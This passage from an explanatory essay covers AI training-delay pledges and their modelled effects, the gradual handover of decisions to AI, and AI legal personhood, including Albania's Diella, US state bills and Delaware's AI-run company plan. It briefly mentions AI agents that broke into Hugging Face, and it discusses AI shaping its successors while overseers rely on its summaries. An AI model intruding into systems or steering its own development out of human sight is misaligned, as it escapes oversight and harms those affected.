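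As an experiment, Anthropic also promised not to use each leading model for research on making future models more capable during the first 14 days after training it. Amodei wants the law to require all leading companies to wait, at first for perhaps 60 to 90 days. The table shows how much time these rules might gain if companies applied them to every new model. The last column comes from *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (Gould and Bostock, 2026).

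| Waiting period | Delay to full automation of AI research (Lifland) | Delay to automation of nearly all white-collar work (Lifland) | Delay to superintelligence (Gould and Bostock) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14 days | 2 weeks | 4 weeks | 37 days |
| 60 to 90 days | 2 months | 3.5 to 5 months | 126 days, for a 60-day wait |

The total delay can exceed a single waiting period because the wait recurs with each model. But research continues during each wait with the previous model, which is only slightly worse, so each wait delays progress by less than its full length. Both sets of estimates come from the AI Futures Project's modelling, so their rough agreement is not independent confirmation. Still, both fall far short of the extra year or two that Amodei hoped for in September. The mathematician Olle Häggström had already compared the September plan to slowing a car in thick fog near the edge of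 the Grand Canyon, when the driver ought to stop. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, Häggström (2026) says that 14 days is a far smaller slowdown than even that comparison allowed for.

A company that pauses alone also cannot delay the frontier by more than its lead over its nearest rival. If it is two months ahead and stops all research for a year, the rival catches up after two months, and the other ten months change only who is in front. Amodei estimates that American companies are rarely more than a few months apart and rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese ones. If so, Anthropic could delay the frontier by a few months at most, and all the American companies together by up to a year. Lifland thinks people need many years to learn how to build superintelligence safely, and concludes that getting that time probably requires a deal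 with China.

The limit is less strict if the rivals depend on the leader. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* estimates that Chinese companies are six to seven months behind, but would be 13 to 14 months behind if they could not learn from American models and methods. If American companies held their models back, Chinese companies would have less to copy and slow down too. Amodei calls a pause "infeasible and undesirable" partly because authoritarian states might build advanced AI first, and this dependence weakens that reason. His other reasons are AI's benefits and his belief that companies can build it safely. Lifland would pause research as soon as possible, then try very hard to negotiate with China, and resume only if the negotiations failed.

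A delay that one company announces is also hard to verify. *Same Song, New Ticker*, on the blog Tech Trenches, notes that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original November date or will see the day training starts. The blog accepts that the company delayed something, because Anthropic had disclosed a delay of "more than a month" in its October securities filing, where a false statement would carry legal risk. The 14-day rule is harder to check because safety research is exempt and Anthropic decides what counts as safety research. A better way to catch a model's mistakes, for instance, might also make the next model more capable. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee, told Fortune (2026) in September that the world needs "predictable, verifiable pacing across the frontier" rather than occasional decisions to slow down.

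Anthropic's shares rose 15.9 per cent on the day it announced the delay, according to WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*. But funds that track a major share index had to buy the stock that day, so the rise is weak evidence that investors reward caution.

### Does handing over tasks add up to handing over power?

A slowdown would give people more time to decide what to let AI do, but AI leaders disagree about how much to let it do. On 25 November, Axios reported in *Scoop: AI leaders clash over surrendering human free will* that some Anthropic employees expect humanity to hand decision-making power to superintelligent AI and think that in many cases it should. This would be a deliberate handover, like the one in the race ending of *AI 2027*. Axios also cited past remarks by Amodei about turning life-critical decisions over to AI. Altman and Alexandr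 Wang, Meta's head of AI, said humans should stay in charge, without naming Anthropic. Anthropic responded that it trains Claude not to undermine human oversight.

Amodei called it "absurd" to suggest that he favours surrendering human free will, according to Newsweek's *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI*. He distinguished between AI that governs society and AI that completes a task, such as driving a car, and said AI should remain subject to democratic processes. Axios stood by its report.

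The distinction works well for one car. The passenger chooses the destination, and the software makes life-critical decisions without governing anybody. But if the same software drives 40,000 cars across a city each day and sends 5 per cent of them down a quiet street to save two minutes, that street gets 2,000 extra cars a day. Each car completes its task, but together they change the city's traffic policy without a vote.

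Something similar could happen inside a government. Suppose an AI system assesses a million disability benefit claims a year and reads the rules slightly more strictly than officials did, approving 55 per cent of claims instead of 60. Then 50,000 more people go without support each year, although no legislator changed the law. Because it decides every claim, the system comes close to making policy.

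Amodei's other condition, democratic control, does more to keep people in charge. A council that counts the cars on each street can order the software to avoid the quiet street. The council needs figures on the software's total effect and the authority to change the rules. It also needs to be able to manage without the software if it has to switch it off, which gets harder as the city's own drivers and planners lose their skills or leave.

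AI research is a harder case because outsiders see little of it. A model might write the code, rank the experiments, filter the training data, grade the next model's answers and summarise the results for the company's leaders. Together, these tasks determine much of what the next model will be like. The leaders could approve every step based only on the model's summaries.

Amodei recognises this problem in research. He calls AI's role in improving AI "a broad spectrum of activities" and criticises people who treat it as all or nothing. His waiting period restricts a whole category of work, whether or not any single task in it is dangerous. Government would need a similar limit on how much people delegate in total, but the distinction between tasks and governing does not provide one. Some critics claim that Anthropic's real plan is to hand power to AI. Mowshowitz argues in *AI #196* that Anthropic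 has no plan for avoiding that outcome.

Altman and Wang's position has the same gap. OpenAI says it is making strong progress towards an AI researcher by March 2028. Such a system could take over most of the tasks that shape OpenAI's later models while people remain formally in charge. To keep people in control, the company would have to specify which decisions its staff must still be able to make without the system's help, and periodically test whether they can.

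## Giving AI an office or legal personhood

Albania made a chatbot a minister in 2025, though people still make the decisions. A company can also let AI make most of its decisions while its staff keep their titles. Some American states have ruled out any legal standing for AI, while Delaware is considering a law that would let an AI run a company. Supporters and opponents of legal personhood for AI both cite companies, which the law treats as actors although they can do nothing without people.

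### What the law gives a company

A legal person is anything the law recognises as having its own rights and duties. *Ensuring AI-run businesses follow the law* (Gervais and Nay, 2023) explains that only persons can sign contracts or file lawsuits. The law recognises both human beings and artificial persons, such as corporations. *The Rights Monster* (Hoel and Aguirre, 2026) repeats the traditional account, which credits the idea of an artificial person to Pope Innocent IV. In about 1250 he described a monastery as a *persona ficta*, or fictional person. It could hold rights, but of a different kind from a human being's, because it had no soul.

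Suppose four friends open a bakery. If they sign a 20-year lease in their own names, the lease is at risk as soon as one of them dies or moves away. If they form a company, the company signs the lease, owns the ovens, borrows money and can sue a supplier over bad flour. The lease, the loan and the lawsuit continue even if all four friends sell their shares. The company usually limits their losses as well. If it closes owing 200,000 and its only assets are ovens worth 50,000, the lenders lose 150,000, while the friends lose only what they put in.

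People have to sign a company's leases and argue for it in court, but their actions bind the company. The company can therefore keep accumulating property and commitments after those people leave, which is how companies became lasting actors. A railway company, for example, can finish a line after everyone who approved it has died.

Legal personhood does not give an entity aims of its own, though. A company that exists only to own somebody's yacht can make contracts and sue, but its owner makes every decision, so it is not a group agent in List and Pettit's sense. A criminal gang with a ruling council might be a group agent even though it has no legal standing.

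### Albania's AI minister

In September 2025, Albanian Prime Minister Edi Rama announced the appointment of Diella, an AI system, as a minister. He said it would manage all competitions for government contracts, award the contracts, and free the process entirely of corruption. Reporter.gr's *Ράμα* noted at the time that the government had not disclosed how people would oversee it. Diella, which appears on screen as a woman in traditional dress, had started that January as an assistant on e-Albania, the website where Albanians apply for official documents. According to *Ministra albanesa creada con IA para combatir la corrupción* (Pérez, 2026), a state agency built it with technology from Microsoft and OpenAI.

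Diella's formal powers are hard to identify. A year after the appointment, ABC Color's *Escándalo de corrupción salpica a Diella, la ministra creada con IA* (2026) reported that Diella had a minister's title but no ministry, staff or budget. Its role in tenders was unclear, and the government had not named anyone as legally responsible for it. The head of the procurement agency said the project was still in development.

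As far as outsiders can tell, then, people still decide who wins contracts. Radio Nacional's *NY Times për Diellën*, a translation of a New York Times report from January 2026, says that Diella helped people apply for government services online, which cut out officials who used to take bribes for speeding up paperwork. Diella was not yet summarising companies' bids, though this was planned. MIR Online's *Transparent, Incorruptible—and Unaccountable?* adds that the government does not intend to leave procurement to Diella alone.

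In December 2025, prosecutors put the director of the agency that built Diella and her deputy under house arrest, linking them to a criminal group accused of rigging tenders. 24 Orë's *OCCRP*, which summarises an investigation by a network of reporters, says Diella's development is not among the suspect contracts. The actress Anila Bisha, whose face and voice Diella uses, sued the government and Rama for €1 million. She had agreed to be the face of a website assistant, not of a minister. Ta Nea's *Δικαστικές περιπέτειες για την πρώτη AI υπουργό* (2026) reports that a court in Tirana refused to suspend the avatar but let the case continue. The opposition calls the appointment unconstitutional, and a case is also before the Constitutional Court.

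Rama has since described the project more modestly. In September 2026 he told the United Nations General Assembly that Albania had introduced an AI "instrument", according to Zëri's *Rama* (2026). In November he announced a second system, Gjoni, for a range of procurement work. Albeu's *After "Diella," "Gjoni" is created* quotes him as promising that anyone with concerns will be able to check the process manually. 24 Orë's *Ministrja Diella prezanton modelin e ri të Prokurimeve të Përqendruara* reproduces a video message from Diella about the new procurement model. According to the script, Diella has 20,000 interactions a day on e-Albania, and procurement is a task ahead.

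None of these reports identifies a contract that went to a different company because of Diella. On that evidence, Diella is not a historical actor, despite its title. The title's effects came from how people interpreted and used it. Strangers now call Bisha "Diella" in the street, and Rama has a symbol of reform to show the European Union, which Albania hopes to join by 2030.

Diella would matter more if it began to score bids, though it might still not stop corruption. An official who wants a certain firm to build a road could require bidders to have built three tunnels in the past two years, knowing that only that firm has. An AI that scored the bids impartially would give that firm the top score. Someone checking the scores by hand would find nothing wrong, because the official rigged the contest when writing the requirement.

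Rama recommended Diella partly because "she has no personal interests". That also makes Diella hard to hold to account, because switching it off would punish nobody. A human minister has a reason to be careful, because parliament can dismiss ministers and prosecutors can charge them.

### States that rule out AI personhood

Hoel and Aguirre count at least four American states that explicitly prohibit AI personhood. Idaho passed its law in 2022 and Utah in 2024. Other states have considered similar bills, mostly because legislators fear that companies will blame their software. Cody Maynard, who sponsored Oklahoma's bill, said that AI should have no more rights than a hammer. He gave the example of a company that blames a crash on its self-driving car (Public Radio Tulsa, *Oklahoma lawmaker proposes bill to prohibit AI from reaching personhood status*, 2026).

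Missouri's bill would go further by declaring AI nonsentient and barring it from owning property, being anyone's spouse or managing a company (KBIA, *Missouri legislators are concerned about artificial intelligence, want regulations*, 2026). The planned Kentucky bill is about crime (Buczek, *Kentucky lawmaker wants to ensure AI cannot shield criminals from responsibility*, 2026). New Jersey's bill has the same aim but would class chatbots as consumer products (Giella, *New Jersey bill aims to hold AI chatbots to a higher standard*, 2026).

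| State | What the bill would do | Latest reported step |
|---|---|---|
| Oklahoma | Deny AI personhood | Filed, January 2026 |
| Missouri | Deny AI personhood and make the owner or user responsible for harm | Senate committee hearing, March 2026 |
| Kentucky | Deny AI personhood and stop people blaming AI for their crimes | Requested for the 2027 session |
| New Jersey | Make chatbot providers liable for injuries to users | In an Assembly committee, November 2026 |

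Denying AI legal personhood leaves open who pays for the harm it causes. After a self-driving car crashes, it could be the car's maker, the company that runs it or perhaps the passenger. New Jersey's bill would make a chatbot's provider liable even if it had taken all reasonable care. Missouri's would make the owner or user liable, so a small shop could have to pay for a fault in a model it had no means of inspecting.

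### Agent, tool or fourth actor

Harari thinks every country will have to decide whether to recognise AIs as legal persons. At the World Economic Forum in Davos in January 2026, he compared AI to a knife that can decide for itself whether to cut salad or commit murder (transcript in Digital Watch's *An Honest Conversation on AI and Humanity*, 2026). He accepts that AIs are not persons in the ordinary sense, because they have neither a body nor a mind, but the law already recognises corporations, rivers in New Zealand and certain gods in India as persons. He said that this was a fiction until now, because executives or trustees made the decisions, but that AIs will soon be able to manage a bank account, file a lawsuit and run a corporation with no human behind them.

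Harari then asked the leaders in the audience what they would do if another country recognised AIs as legal persons first. If the United States recognised millions of AIs and they founded millions of companies, other countries would have to admit those companies or cut themselves off from part of the American economy. Harari thinks that delaying would also be a decision. Bots have acted as persons on social media for at least a decade, and he thinks it is now too late to ask whether they should.

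The social media example also weakens the case for treating personhood as the central question. Those bots influenced people without legal recognition, so refusing to recognise AIs would not stop them influencing people. Harari also called AIs immigrants who will probably be loyal to a corporation or government overseas. If they are, that corporation or government is the more important actor. A country that wanted to recognise AIs would also have to decide how to count them. Somebody could start a thousand copies of a model in an afternoon, and lawmakers would need to decide whether they were one person or a thousand.

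Margaryan (2025), in *AI is not an agent*, answered an earlier version of Harari's claim, which he made on the American television programme *The Daily Show*. Margaryan, a professor at Copenhagen Business School, says that an agent acts with forethought and intention, regulates its own conduct and reflects on itself. Machines cannot do this, Margaryan argues, so AI is an advanced tool that should stay under human control. Margaryan also argues that calling AI a rival takes agency away from ordinary people and in practice gives it to whoever designs and controls the machines.

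Part of this disagreement is about what "agency" means. List's three conditions for it require less than Margaryan's, and the agents that broke into Hugging Face at least appeared to show forethought. Margaryan's point about power is stronger, and it resembles the worry that calling those agents "rogue" would shift blame from OpenAI. But calling an AI a "tool" can also mislead, because it suggests that the user chose the result. A manager who rejects 500 job applicants on a program's advice may not know why it ranked them last.

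*The Digital Gorilla* (Parra-Orlandoni, Schnyder and Mallet, 2026) proposes treating some advanced AI systems as a fourth societal actor, beside people, the state and enterprises. The paper calls this "a functional, not ontological, claim", meaning that it concerns what the systems do in society and not what they are. The proposal grants AI no personhood and does not depend on whether AI is conscious. The paper's evidence is that AI systems already screen job applicants, decide on loans, select the news people see and make financial trades, all with little human involvement.

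Parra-Orlandoni and colleagues argue that laws keep going wrong because legislators treat AI as something familiar, such as a product or a platform. New Jersey's bill is an example. Product law suits a user whom a chatbot has injured, but it does little if a chatbot gradually changes what a whole country believes. They would instead ask how much power AI has in each of five forms: economic, epistemic (over what people know), narrative, authoritative and physical. They would then give the other three actors ways to check that power, much as a constitution separates the powers of government.

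The idea of a fourth actor is useful for finding decisions that nobody is watching. It is less convincing as a description of a single actor, because a bank's loan software and a newspaper's recommendation system share no aim. Like enterprises, the fourth actor is a category that may contain many actors. Some systems that Parra-Orlandoni and colleagues would include may not belong in it. If a bank sets its loan software to reject risky borrowers and can change the setting tomorrow, the bank holds the power over those borrowers.

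### A company with an AI in charge

Delaware may soon test what legal recognition does. Its draft law, which the legislature is due to take up in January 2027, would create a type of company called an "Artificial Intelligence Company", with no directors, managers or employees. The company could own property, make contracts and go to court in its own name, as its AI directed. The scheme would begin as a 30-month trial. State officials would choose the participants, and each company would have to tell the businesses it dealt with that it was autonomous. Fasken's *AI In The Boardroom E5* (2026) notes that Delaware was home to 68 per cent of the Fortune 500 list of large American companies in 2022, so other states pay attention to its company law.

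Every such company would need one member, either a person or another company, to supply its capital. Suppose the member puts in $100,000 and the AI makes a mistake that costs customers $5 million. The customers could collect what the company had. The member would owe the rest only if it had kept the company short of capital or had used it to commit fraud or break the law. The law professor David Hoffman worries about "outsourcing liability", according to WHYY's *‘Not putting brakes on’: Delaware pursues AI-run companies initiative*. TechRadar's *This US state wants to let AI set up and run an* reports that James Comer, the Republican who chairs the House Oversight Committee, warned Delaware's governor that the plan could protect powerful AI companies and their investors. Delaware's secretary of state, Charuni Patibanda-Sanchez, replies that the aim is to define exactly who is liable.

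A minimum level of capital may not be enough to cover the damage AI entities cause. *Zucca on Personhood for AI Entities* (Solum, 2026) presents a paper by Claudio Zucca, who points out that these entities cost almost nothing to create. An owner with 1 million could split it among 20 companies with 50,000 each. If one of them caused an accident that did 1 million of damage, it could pay only 5 per cent, while a single company holding all the money could pay in full. Zucca adds that many entities may run on the same model. If a fault in the model made all 20 companies cause such an accident at once, there would be 1 million to cover 20 million of damage. The model's developer is best placed to prevent this, but under current rules it would bear only a small fraction of the cost.

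Owners would be protected from the first day, whether the AI in charge was a capable agent or a simple script. It is less certain whether the law would also create an actor. An AI that already picks suppliers and sets prices would go on doing so, and the law would only be recognizing what it already did. But the business would gain lasting property and contracts. If its member later replaced the AI with another developer's model, the company would keep its name, money and debts, so the lasting actor would be the company, with the AI as its current manager.

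### When nobody owns the agent

Delaware's plan at least requires a member. Gervais and Nay noted in 2023 that some states already allow a limited liability company to have no members, for instance after all its members have died. They worried that an AI could run such a company and trade in digital currency with no person behind it. Courts generally apply the law of a company's home state to its internal affairs, so one permissive state could be enough for such a company to operate nationwide. Missouri's ban on AI managers might not keep it out. John Nay now heads Norm AI, which is promoting Delaware's proposal with the state.

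An agent may not even need a company. If it earns 300 a month from advertising and pays 200 for the computer it runs on, it can keep running after the person who started it dies or forgets about it. If it then defrauds somebody, the victim has no owner to sue, and a court cannot fine a program that is not a legal person. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a study for the Australian government, examines agents that deal with one another on the open internet, where no central authority governs them. It concludes that no existing actor is responsible for some of the risks.

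The best argument for some form of recognition is that a registered entity with its own money gives a victim somebody to sue. But registration could do that without making the AI a legal person, if a human had to answer for each agent. Hoel and Aguirre recommend roughly this. They want natural persons to control AI systems, the systems to be registered, and their decisions to be readable in court. Banks and hosting companies could enforce the rule by refusing to serve unregistered agents. The rule would be much less effective against an agent that keeps its money in digital currency and rents computers in a country that does not require customers to disclose who runs them.
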